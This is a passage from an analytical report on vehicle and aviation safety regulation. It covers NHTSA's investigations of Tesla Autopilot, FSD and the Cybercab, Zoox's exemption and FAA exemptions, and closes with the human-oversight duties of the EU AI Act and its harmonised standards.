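Tesla sent the remedy to cars as a software update with five parts: an option to switch on Autopilot with one pull of the stalk, stricter checks near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway, closer monitoring just after activation, a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings, and larger alerts on some models. The single pull was meant to reduce confusion about which functions were on, because steering by hand would switch off both automatic steering and cruise control, and the car would noticeably slow down.

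By January 2026, 2,007,492 vehicles, or 98.8 percent of those recalled, had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a garage visit come close to that rate. But the figure counts only installed updates, and drivers may pay no more attention than before.

Within months, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall was adequate. It did so on 25 April 2024, the day it published its evidence. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update, preliminary tests, and an opt-in part of the remedy that owners could easily reverse. That part was the single-pull setting, which the agency's testers could change while driving. With the cabin camera covered, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the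 extra monitoring after the recall, and it had released other updates outside the recall for problems NHTSA had raised.

The 20 crashes are weaker evidence than they seem. They happened in the four and a half months after the recall, a rate of fewer than 5 a month. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 18 a month. The lower rate may not mean that the update made the cars safer, because the later count covers only cars known to have it, many cars got it late, and reports of recent crashes were still coming in. To find out, the agency would need the crashes per million miles on Autopilot with and without the update, and only Tesla knows the mileage. NHTSA asked for the mileage week by week, along with any test on human participants that Tesla had used to validate the changes.

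More than two and a half years later, the query still appears to be open, and NHTSA has not announced whether the remedy was adequate. In November 2026, the agency also opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over whether a software fix was adequate, this time for how the driverless cars behave around school buses, CBT News reported.

### The warning Tesla did not answer

The NTSB had identified the problem years earlier. In September 2017, after a fatal crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing its path, it made two recommendations to Tesla and five other carmakers. The first was to prevent drivers from using such systems in conditions the systems were not designed for. The second was to find better ways than measuring force on the steering wheel to sense whether a driver is engaged.

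The other five companies replied and described their plans. Tesla had still not formally replied in October 2021, when the NTSB publicly criticized the company. *Tesla Submits Partial Response In NHTSA Probe But It's Confidential* (Mihalascu, 2021) covered that dispute and the early stage of NHTSA's investigation. By then Tesla had started using the cabin camera in some cars to check on drivers. The 2023 recall partly addressed both recommendations by adding monitoring and stricter checks off the highway, but it still let drivers use Autosteer on roads Tesla had not designed it for. The NTSB can only make recommendations, so Tesla faced no legal penalty for the six years between the recommendations and the recall.

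### The Full Self-Driving investigations

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also handles city streets and traffic lights, but the driver must still supervise it. NHTSA has two main investigations into FSD.

NHTSA opened the older one, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crashes in glare, fog or dust. FSD relies entirely on cameras and is meant to detect when visibility is too poor for them and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it warned the driver only immediately before impact or not at all, and it lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. In March 2026, when the case covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002.

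NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash to the agency on 27 June 2024 and started work on a better detection system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, that update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a 24-part request, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked how long the system takes to notice poor visibility and alert the driver, and demanded everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. According to Electrek (2026), the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The request is the latest public step, and NHTSA has not asked for a recall.

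The other investigation, PE25012, opened in October 2025 and covers 2,882,566 vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes cars that broke traffic laws, for example by driving through red lights. The agency wrote to Tesla that December about 62 complaints, then gave the company five more weeks, until 23 February 2026, to answer (Ott, in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). The case still appears to be a preliminary evaluation.

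### Why resistance pays

Suppose a redesign costs $300 million, and the manufacturer thinks the regulator has a 30 percent chance of giving up if the manufacturer resists. Resisting then costs 0.7 × 300 = $210 million on average, $90 million less than complying. That advantage disappears if the manufacturer expects to pay a penalty of about $129 million when it loses (90 / 0.7). This is close to the most NHTSA could have fined Tesla in 2024 for refusing to answer its questions. But a company that answers on time and sincerely disputes the defect may owe no fine.

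The company also gains by delaying, because it keeps the money longer and sells more of the old product. For aircraft, pilot training can matter as much as the redesign. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each MAX if the airline's pilots needed simulator training, so even a small cockpit change could be expensive if it required that training.

The manufacturer also benefits when the cause of an accident is disputed. When a person is supposed to be in control, there is nearly always something they could have done better. Boeing could blame the crews and Tesla the drivers, often with some justification, and the regulator then has to show that the design made the mistake likely.

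To do that, it needs data that the company holds. According to NHTSA, limits in how Tesla stored and labelled its data may have led to under-reporting of FSD crashes. In August 2025, the agency also opened an audit of crash reports that Tesla had submitted late. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had since fixed (NHTSA (2025)). Such faults may be innocent, but a company that benefits from delay has little reason to find them quickly. They also affect what the public knows. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) argued that a Reuters investigation into Tesla's safety claims for FSD had exposed dangerous gaps in the agency's own data.

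Resisting can be expensive for the manufacturer. In August 2025, a Florida jury awarded about $243 million against Tesla over a fatal 2019 crash in which Autopilot was on, which is more than NHTSA's maximum fine. The grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing many billions of dollars. But both losses came only after people had died, and executives may discount a loss that is large, distant and uncertain.

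Manufacturers have less reason to refuse a recall when the fix is a software update, which can cost very little to distribute. Tesla could accept a recall while denying the defect, then send out an update whose value nobody outside the company could measure. The dispute then shifts to whether the fix works.

### Whether escalating penalties would help

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a general answer in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. A regulator should start with persuasion, because most companies will cooperate and punishment makes them defensive. If a company does not cooperate, the regulator should move to warnings, then fines, and finally to taking away its licence. When the company improves, the regulator should ease off. They drew this as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base. They argued that persuasion works largely because everyone knows the regulator can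 and will use the most severe penalties if needed.

The FAA's handling of Boeing's factories since 2024 fits the theory well. The agency imposed a production cap that hurt Boeing, set conditions, and relaxed its controls in steps as the data improved. It had already shown, by grounding the 737 MAX for 20 months, that it would use its most severe measure.

The FAA's response to the MAX crashes fits the theory less well. The agency went straight from a pilot procedure to a grounding because of a second accident, not because Boeing had become less cooperative. In the theory, the sanctions at the top of the pyramid punish defiance, but a regulator has to ground a dangerous aircraft even if the manufacturer has been helpful throughout. Starting gently makes sense for paperwork and factory routines, where one more month of violations is tolerable, but not for a fault that can kill everyone on board.

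With Tesla, NHTSA has stayed near the base of the enforcement pyramid. It asked questions, held meetings, obtained a voluntary recall, doubted the result and asked more questions. It has not ordered an Autopilot recall or gone to court for one. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect grudging, minimal compliance, since the top of NHTSA's pyramid is a lawsuit that could take years and that the agency might lose. The recall looks much like that, but one case cannot confirm the theory, and NHTSA may have held back because its evidence was incomplete. The theory also depends on the regulator being able to tell whether a company is cooperating, and NHTSA can't yet tell whether Tesla's remedy was a serious attempt.

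### Whether a specific requirement is easier to enforce

Another Tesla recall is an unusually close comparison. In January 2024, weeks after the Autopilot recall, NHTSA found during a routine check that the letters in the brake, parking and antilock warnings on a Model Y's screen were smaller than the 3.2 mm minimum in the federal brake standards. Tesla recalled about 2.2 million vehicles within a month and fixed them with a software update.

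| | Autopilot controls | Warning letters |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | No defect that poses an unreasonable risk | Letters at least 3.2 mm high |
| Evidence | 956 crashes, data logs, comparison with other makers | A measurement of the screen |
| Time from opening or discovery to recall | 28 months | Less than a month |
| Dispute over the remedy | Still open | None |

The company, the size of the fleet and the method of repair were about the same, so the form of the rule probably explains much of the difference. It doesn't explain all of it, because larger letters cost Tesla no sales, while stricter driver monitoring annoys customers. The comparison also shows the danger of judging rules by how easily a regulator can enforce them, since the small letters probably put few people at risk, while inattentive drivers killed people.

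The United States has no standard like UN Regulation 171, which sets time limits on drivers looking away from the road. If it had one, NHTSA could have tested a Tesla with its camera covered and learned in a day whether it complied, without waiting for crashes. The agency would also have had a set threshold to apply in its recall query. Instead, it now has to decide how much driver monitoring is enough while it investigates whether Tesla provides it.

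Aviation shows that a general standard can be enforced quickly. The FAA took three days to ground the MAX, using a broad emergency power and without citing a particular rule that MCAS had broken. It could do so because the order took effect immediately and Boeing then had to show that the aircraft was safe. NHTSA, by contrast, has the burden of proof throughout a dispute, and a specific requirement helps it mainly by making its case easier to prove.

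NHTSA would still need the general defect standard for hazards that no specific requirement covers. A Tesla could meet every limit on where the driver looks and still fail to warn the driver that the sun has blinded its cameras. For such cases, Congress could move some of the burden to the manufacturer, for example by requiring it to switch off a disputed driver-assistance feature until it produces the mileage and crash data NHTSA has requested. Drivers would temporarily lose a convenience but could still use their cars.

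## Handling designs the rules did not foresee

A specific requirement is easy to enforce while products still have the part it covers. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat driverless taxi, has no brake pedal, although the US brake standard requires a foot control. Most robotaxi companies avoid this problem by using cars that still have a steering wheel and pedals. There are four ways to handle a design that does not fit the rules, and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, has tried two of them.

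| Approach | Who has to prove what | How long it takes | Who decides what control people keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the rule as inapplicable | The regulator has to prove a violation | No wait for the manufacturer, but the dispute can last years | The manufacturer |
| Exemption | The manufacturer has to show that the product is safe enough without the feature | About 11 months for Zoox | The regulator, through conditions |
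| Special condition | The regulator writes a requirement, and the manufacturer shows that it is met | Usually months, during certification | The regulator, for one design |
| New rule | The regulator has to justify the change | Often years | The regulator, for every design |

### Certifying a car without a brake pedal

Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened audit AQ26002 the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) gives the number of vehicles as about 1,000. Tesla had certified that they met "all applicable" federal safety standards, but that wording doesn't show whether it considered some standards inapplicable.

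A week later NHTSA issued a special order, which requires answers under oath. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the order contains 21 requests, one of them about which standards Tesla thinks do not apply to a car with no driver. Failing to answer fully can cost $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven*. An officer who signs a false answer could also face prison.

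Tesla has made little of its reasoning public. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), Tesla's position is that the Cybercab already complies and therefore needs no exemption. Lars Moravy, Tesla's engineering chief, told investors that the company had been "open and honest" with NHTSA about the car for years.

The answers were due on 30 September. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla replied, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." As of early December, the audit still appears to be open, and NHTSA has not announced a finding.

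### Whether the foot-brake rule applies

Lambert expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers were never meant for a car that does all the driving. Zoox made a similar argument to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying that mirrors, wipers, a defroster and a foot brake made sense for human drivers but not for its robotaxi. The argument has some merit, because a brake pedal protects nobody if no one is supposed to press it, and a passenger who stepped on it by accident could cause a crash.

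The text of Standard 135 weighs against Tesla, though, because it makes no exception for cars without drivers. NHTSA has exempted Zoox from parts of the standard and proposed removing the brake-control requirement for driverless cars. It would have little need to do either if the requirement did not apply to them. Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) reports that NHTSA had already said publicly that a manufacturer could not certify a vehicle to the standard without a foot-operated service brake.

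Michael Brooks, head of the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, sees no "reasonable interpretation" under which the Cybercab complies, according to International Business Times' *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi*. He is probably right about the foot brake, unless Tesla's confidential answer contains an argument or hardware that outsiders have not thought of.

Accepting Tesla's likely argument would also cause problems beyond this one car. If manufacturers may decide that a requirement's purpose does not fit their product, the requirement becomes a general rule that each manufacturer interprets alone, and US car law has no approval step at which an official could disagree.

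The special order covers several other features designed for a driver, including mirrors, the gear display and turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back.

### Controls that come off

In its audit notice, NHTSA describes the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached" manual controls. The word "permanently" matters because Tesla might have certified the car with a steering wheel and pedals attached and then removed them. NHTSA asks in its special order whether Tesla did this.

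Some Cybercabs do have a steering wheel and pedals for testing, according to Tesla's guide for emergency crews. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* reports that four of the eight crashes involved these test cars, including one at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia. The other four occurred at 5 mph or less and involved cars in the driverless service in Austin.

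Federal law prohibits manufacturers from making required safety equipment inoperative. If Tesla relied on attached pedals when it certified the car, removing them before delivery may violate that ban. If it certified the car without pedals, the car had no foot control to certify. Tesla could argue that a pedal kept at the depot still counts because staff can attach it when needed, but nobody could use that pedal to stop a Cybercab in traffic. Tesla needs the temporary controls only if the foot-brake rule applies, and in that case they probably do not help.

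### What happened when Zoox tried this

Zoox certified its own vehicle without driving controls in July 2022. NHTSA (2025) gives the dates of what followed:

- September 2022: NHTSA issued a special order, which Zoox answered in November.
- March 2023: NHTSA opened an audit, which eventually covered 64 vehicles.
- December 2024: After inspecting two vehicles, NHTSA reported "multiple apparent noncompliances".
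- June 2025: Zoox asked for an exemption to demonstrate the vehicles.
- August 2025: NHTSA granted it and closed the audit. Zoox had to cover or remove every statement that the vehicles met all the standards.

The inspection report came 27 months after the special order. On the same schedule, NHTSA would report on the Cybercab in December 2028. By then the brake standard may have changed, and the agency could find that Tesla had violated a requirement that no longer exists. The old certification would still be false, but there would be much less reason to take the cars off the road.

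NHTSA has moved faster this time, with an audit on the first day of service, and it has sworn answers that should make its case easier to build. But it still has to establish a violation and, if Tesla refuses a recall, prove it in court. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who studies driverless cars, warned that a "creative interpretation" of the standards could take regulators years to resolve while Tesla kept operating.

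### Asking for an exemption

An exemption shifts the burden of proof to the manufacturer. Under Part 555 of NHTSA's regulations, a manufacturer can ask to sell a limited number of vehicles that do not meet a standard. Zoox had to show that meeting the standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. NHTSA also had to find the exemption consistent with the public interest.

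Because the test is overall safety, a manufacturer can make up for a missing feature with something else, but it needs a lot of evidence. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists what NHTSA now expects from applicants, including the conditions in which the car can drive, its test mileage, its fallback when something fails, how it deals with emergency crews, and a safety case.

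Zoox applied on 22 August 2025 for exemption from parts of eight standards on windscreen defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, glazing and crash protection. NHTSA asked for more information and then opened a 30-day comment period in March 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026). The docket received 120 comments and contains redacted versions of Zoox's application and answers, so outsiders can criticize at least part of the company's argument, which they cannot do with Tesla's one-sentence file.

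NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year and charge for rides, but it may not sell them to the public. It planned to start paid service in Las Vegas on 10 August.

The law caps an exemption at 2,500 vehicles a year, which explains why Tesla would rather not apply. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wants to build millions of Cybercabs. So far the cap would hardly have restricted Tesla, since the audit covers only about 1,000 cars, and the main drawback of an exemption would have been delay. Tesla could still apply for those cars, because NHTSA changed Part 555 in July to allow exemptions for vehicles already built.

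### What control is left, and for whom

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, was confident that Zoox's equipment exceeded the equivalent requirements but still wanted to make sure that the automated driving would work properly, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*. The exemption deals with the driving through conditions. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describes several of them:

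- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times.
- The vehicles may not drive in bad weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight.
- Zoox must report crashes, traffic citations, lane departures and cases in which the automated driving disengages.
- NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke permission to operate, and can order the whole fleet to stop if it finds an imminent danger.

NHTSA calls these permissions Operational Authorizations and can widen them as the technology improves. The power to stop the fleet resembles the FAA's power to ground an aircraft. NHTSA has no equally quick power over ordinary cars.

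NHTSA's (2025) letter for Zoox's earlier demonstration exemption describes in more detail what remote staff do. While the vehicles operated, an assistant had to be "attentive and prepared" to make each one stop, stay stopped or pull over. Staff could drive a vehicle remotely only for short tasks such as recovering it. Each month, Zoox had to report any vehicle that lost its connection to the operations centre for more than 15 seconds. At 45 mph, the highest speed the letter allowed, a disconnected car would travel about 300 metres in 15 seconds without anyone at the centre being able to stop it.

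The public text of the letter sets no maximum number of vehicles per assistant and no response time. Its requirement that assistants be "attentive" is hard to check, for the same reason that a rule requiring drivers to pay attention is. Bainbridge's point about watching a display on which little happens applies to these assistants as much as to plant operators. An assistant can probably help a car that is stuck and has asked for guidance, but the car has to respond on its own to a child running into the road.

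Passengers have less control. The Cybercab's only physical control is an emergency stop button above the screen, according to *Tesla Cybercab Makes D.C. Debut as NHTSA Signals Major Regulatory Rollback*, a post by the parts seller TParts. Under the demonstration exemption, Zoox's passengers could talk to the remote centre at any time. A stop button helps a passenger who sees that something is wrong, but a passenger who stops the car on a railway crossing also needs a way to get it moving again.

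Police and firefighters have the most trouble, because they often need a car to move and there is no driver to tell. In an open letter of 8 July 2026, Morrison described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with them. Zoox then recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke. The demonstration exemption required Zoox to have staff available to go to any vehicle and move it, but the public text did not specify how soon they had to arrive. Tesla's guide for emergency crews describes functions on the Cybercab's screen that authorized staff can use under controlled conditions, according to Playtech's *Tesla vrea să țină secrete explicațiile despre siguranța Cybercab*.

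A specific requirement would work well here. The demonstration letter already required Zoox to report any vehicle stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes. NHTSA could turn that into a limit by requiring that someone, on site or remotely, be able to clear a blocked lane within a fixed time after the police ask. Testers could measure that time without waiting for an accident.

### Taking an exemption back

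An exemption is temporary, so the regulator can review the results and refuse to renew it. Older Cessna Citation business jets normally need two pilots, but exemptions had allowed one pilot to fly them. In September 2026, the FAA refused to extend some of these exemptions and withdrew others, 13 of the 14 in all. The accident rate for aircraft flown under the exemptions had been about twice that of the comparison group.

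That rate was per aircraft, not per flight hour, so it is difficult to interpret. Suppose the exempted jets had two accidents a year per 1,000 aircraft and the others had one (these numbers are invented). If the exempted jets flew 400 hours a year each and the others 200, both groups would have five accidents per million hours, and flying alone would look no more dangerous. If the exempted jets flew only 100 hours, they would have 20 per million, four times the rate of the others. Differences in the pilots' experience or the age of the aircraft could also distort the comparison.

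The FAA could reasonably act on this evidence anyway, because exemption holders have to show that their way of operating is safe enough, and they were in the best position to supply the missing hours. NHTSA had a similar gap in its data on Tesla's Autopilot, but it had to prove a defect, so the missing mileage helped Tesla. A regulator that grants an exemption should require the holder to report hours or miles from the start. NHTSA did so in Zoox's demonstration letter, which required monthly mileage for every vehicle.

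The Citation case also differs from Zoox's because the aircraft still needs a pilot, whereas Zoox's vehicle has no driver to use the missing pedal. The Citation exemption removed the person who could have noticed the pilot's mistakes or taken over.

### Writing a rule for one design

In aviation, the FAA can write a special condition when a design meets the existing rules but does something regulators never considered. The condition must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. An exemption does not help in such cases because the design already meets the rules.

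In October 2026, the FAA proposed a special condition for an Embraer system that automates takeoff. Pilots normally raise the nose themselves at a speed calculated beforehand, and the takeoff performance rules assume that crews of average skill can do this consistently. If a computer raises the nose, the manufacturer also has to consider what happens when it acts too early, too late or not at all.

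The pilots keep their controls, unlike the passengers in a robotaxi, so safety depends on whether they notice a failure and respond in time. At an assumed 140 knots, an aircraft covers 72 metres a second. If the system failed to raise the nose and the pilots took four seconds to do it themselves, the response time Boeing relied on for the 737 MAX, the aircraft would use another 288 metres of runway. A sound condition for such a system would therefore require the manufacturer to test how long ordinary crews take to respond and to include the extra distance in its takeoff calculations. It would also have to cover the system raising the nose too early, when pilots may have even less time.

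Special conditions divide the work sensibly. The FAA decides what the system must achieve, the public can comment, and the manufacturer has to prove compliance before selling aircraft with it. This usually takes months but can happen alongside the rest of the certification. The main weakness is that someone has to recognize that the feature is new, which Boeing's engineers did not do with MCAS.

US car law has no direct equivalent. The conditions on Zoox's exemption serve much the same purpose, but NHTSA could impose them only because Zoox asked for an exemption. A company that certifies its own car, as Tesla did, faces no such conditions.

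### Changing the rule for everyone

In June 2026, NHTSA proposed removing the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brake controls from vehicles designed never to be driven by a person. Vehicles that keep manual controls would still have to meet the existing requirements. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, both kinds of vehicle would have to stop within the same distances as before, but those without a pedal would follow a different test procedure.

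The proposal is not final, although some websites have reported it as adopted. In April, Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026) reported that Tesla had designed the Cybercab to meet "updated" standards, but NHTSA did not propose the change until June. NHTSA extended the comment period in July. In September, it confirmed that the existing standards remain in force and said it hoped to finish its updates "in the coming months". According to Primary Ignition, the brake change is unlikely to take effect before 2028.

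Keeping the stopping distances and dropping the pedal is a sensible way to modernize the standard, since the distance is what protects people. But the current test starts when force reaches the pedal. Without a pedal, it would need another starting point, such as the moment the computer sends the command to brake. The time the computer takes to detect a hazard would then fall outside the test, as a human driver's reaction time does now. At 100 km/h, a computer that took an extra half second to detect a hazard would travel another 14 metres before braking, and the test result would be the same. States test human drivers before licensing them, but NHTSA is still developing separate performance standards for automated driving. Until it has them, it would have to rely on its power to order recalls for defects.

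The phrase "designed never to be driven by a person" could also cause disputes. Some Cybercabs have a steering wheel and pedals for testing, and NHTSA let Zoox's staff drive its vehicles remotely to recover them. The final rule should specify whether a vehicle with removable controls or remote driving fits that description. Otherwise, a manufacturer could call a car driverless when certifying its brakes but drivable when that is more convenient. NHTSA's announcement does not mention any replacement control for passengers, so a car could comply without even a stop button.

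Zoox's exemption covers eight standards, so a new brake rule alone will not replace it. By the end of July 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* listed formal proposals for three of them (defrosting, wipers and brakes). If the rest are not finished by the end of July 2028, Zoox will need an extension.

A broader FAA proposal, also published on 26 June 2026, would write solutions that the agency has approved repeatedly into the rules for airliners and their engines. The FAA says this would reduce the number of exemptions, special conditions and findings that a design is equally safe by other means. It expects lower costs and faster certification with at least the same level of safety. The FAA has extended the comment period, and this proposal is not final either.

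The argument for the FAA's plan is much the same as the argument for any specific requirement that covers many similar designs. The plan would also give a small company the same terms as one with a large legal department.

However, an exemption that has been granted repeatedly is not necessarily safe. The FAA had allowed single-pilot flights in older Citations under 14 separate exemptions before it acted on the accident figures. If it had made that permission a permanent rule, it would have needed another rulemaking to end the permission, and would have had to justify the change with accident rates that did not account for flight hours. Before writing an exemption into law, a regulator should check how the exempted products have performed and carry over any conditions that kept them safe.

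## Requiring human oversight of AI software

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mostly a general rule because it has to cover software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers, identifies faces in a crowd and sorts patients in an emergency department. The EU is relying on technical standards to supply the details. Regulators of aircraft and cars can write more specific rules because they know roughly what kind of machine they are dealing with and who is supposed to control it.

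### What Article 14 requires

The main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, under both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Approving every recommendation without reading it is probably a foreseeable misuse, though the article gives no examples.

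| What overseers must be able to do | Form of the duty | What an inspector can check directly |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | General | Whether the instructions describe the limitations |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a machine | General | Whether there is a warning or training material |
| Interpret the output correctly | General | Whether there is a tool that explains the output |
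| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Partly specific | Whether each function works |
| Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure | Mostly specific | Whether the system stops, and what happens then |
| For remote biometric identification, have two people confirm a match separately | Specific | Whether the records show two confirmations |

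For the first three duties, the evidence available to an inspector is only loosely related to the law's intended result. An overseer can have a manual that describes every limitation of a system and still misread the system's scores. The provider also only has to enable overseers to carry out these duties, "as appropriate and proportionate", and does not have to show that they do.

The duty on automation bias is the weakest because it concerns only awareness, and someone who knows that people over-trust machines can still over-trust one.

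Article 14 sets no time limits, unlike UN Regulation 171, which applies a 5-second limit to a driver looking away from the road. This matters little for software that ranks job applicants overnight, but when a system acts within seconds, a stop button is useful only if the overseer can press it in time. Stopping a system also leaves its earlier decisions in place, so if hiring software has sent 400 rejections before anyone notices a fault, the overseer needs the power to reverse them. A "safe state" is hard to define for a triage tool, because a hospital that relies on it still has patients to triage after it stops.

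### Two people for a biometric match

The most specific requirement covers remote biometric identification, which typically compares faces on camera with those in a database. The organisation using the system (the deployer) may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

In an invented example, a system produces 1,000 false matches, and each reviewer, working alone, would wrongly confirm 20 percent of them. One reviewer would let 200 through, and two reviewers whose mistakes were unrelated would let 40 through (0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000). But if the second reviewer sees the first one's answers and agrees with 80 percent of the wrong ones, 160 get through. The benefit of a second reviewer therefore depends mostly on the requirement that the two work "separately". Even then, both look at the same two photographs, so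 a stranger who closely resembles the suspect may well fool both.

The requirement for a second reviewer does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do great harm in those settings, and Article 14 does not specify a substitute for the second reviewer.

### What the deployer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, such as hospitals, banks and employers. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious enough risk, they must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

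Splitting the duties this way leaves a gap, because neither article limits the overseer's caseload. The provider designs the system without knowing who will oversee it, and the deployer decides how many cases that person handles, since Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A bank that gives a credit officer 240 applications in an eight-hour day allows two minutes for each, however good the interface is. Banks also have an easier monitoring duty, which they fulfil by following the internal governance rules of financial services law.

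Deployers may also misjudge what counts as evidence of human oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), reports that teams assume an organisational chart is enough. A chart can identify the overseer, but it can't show whether that person has time to check the system or authority to overrule it.

In 2026 the EU also loosened the Act's separate duty on AI literacy. Companies must now help their staff learn about AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Act still requires overseers to be competent but does not define competence.

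### How standards are meant to fill in the details

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these duties into requirements that a company can build and test, much as ASTM's standards do for small aircraft. According to the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* (June 2025), following a cited standard creates a presumption of compliance only for the parts of the law that the standard covers. Before citing a standard, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the Act, and an annex maps the standard's clauses to the legal requirements.

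The drafters first planned to put human oversight in the standard EN 18229-1. In February 2026, *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), by the German engineering association VDE, still described it as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. The drafters then moved transparency and human oversight to a separate project, which ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026) records that Serbia's standards institute registered on 11 March. EN 18229-1 now covers only logging and went out for public comment on 28 May, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026).

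Human oversight is now the subject of a draft called prEN 18229-3. Its table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the German standards body, lists three kinds of measure: reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening when an alert goes off, and monitoring continuously. Other clauses deal with:

- the time available to react, and what to do when no human could intervene in real time
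- overseers who have too much to do or face conflicting demands
- the functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for reaching a safe state
- technical barriers that hold back a biometric match until people have reviewed it, and ways to keep the reviewers independent

These are sensible topics, and the first two address things that Article 14 leaves out. However, the clauses on automation bias, including the one on testing for it, take up less than a page of the roughly 30-page draft, which leaves very little room to specify sample sizes, realistic test conditions and pass marks. Providers will probably have to choose their own, as aircraft manufacturers do under section 25.1302.

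The public comment period in Germany closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN, so the text may still change.

### The decision to speed up drafting

By October 2025 the work was so late that the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already involved would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The larger working groups would then give final comments on each draft before it went to the public. A draft that did well at the public stage could skip the formal vote. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

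Several members of the technical committee objected to the plan because they thought it could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, the law firm CMS reported in *Speed vs Safety* (2025). Some drafters argued that it was likely to seriously harm standardisation. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that every national member could still comment.

Public comments may come too late to matter, though, because if a draft skips the vote, the drafters deal with them in the next version. If a hospital association pointed out that the clause on reaction time was unworkable, CEN and CENELEC could still publish the clause, and providers could rely on it once the Commission had cited the standard. The Commission's review would be the main remaining safeguard.

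Still, a carefully agreed standard does not help companies if it is published after they have to comply. A faster process seems defensible if the second version follows quickly, but CEN and CENELEC have promised only to begin preparing that version immediately after the first is published.

### What the Official Journal contains so far

Only one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, appears to have been listed in the Official Journal. It covers quality management, the procedures a provider uses to run its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first standard to support the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

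A provider can therefore follow a cited standard for its paperwork and procedures, but not for what its overseers see on the screen. Until the Commission cites a standard on human oversight, providers have to show in their own way that they comply with Article 14. Some national guidance exists, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, but it is not binding.

### The 2026 delay

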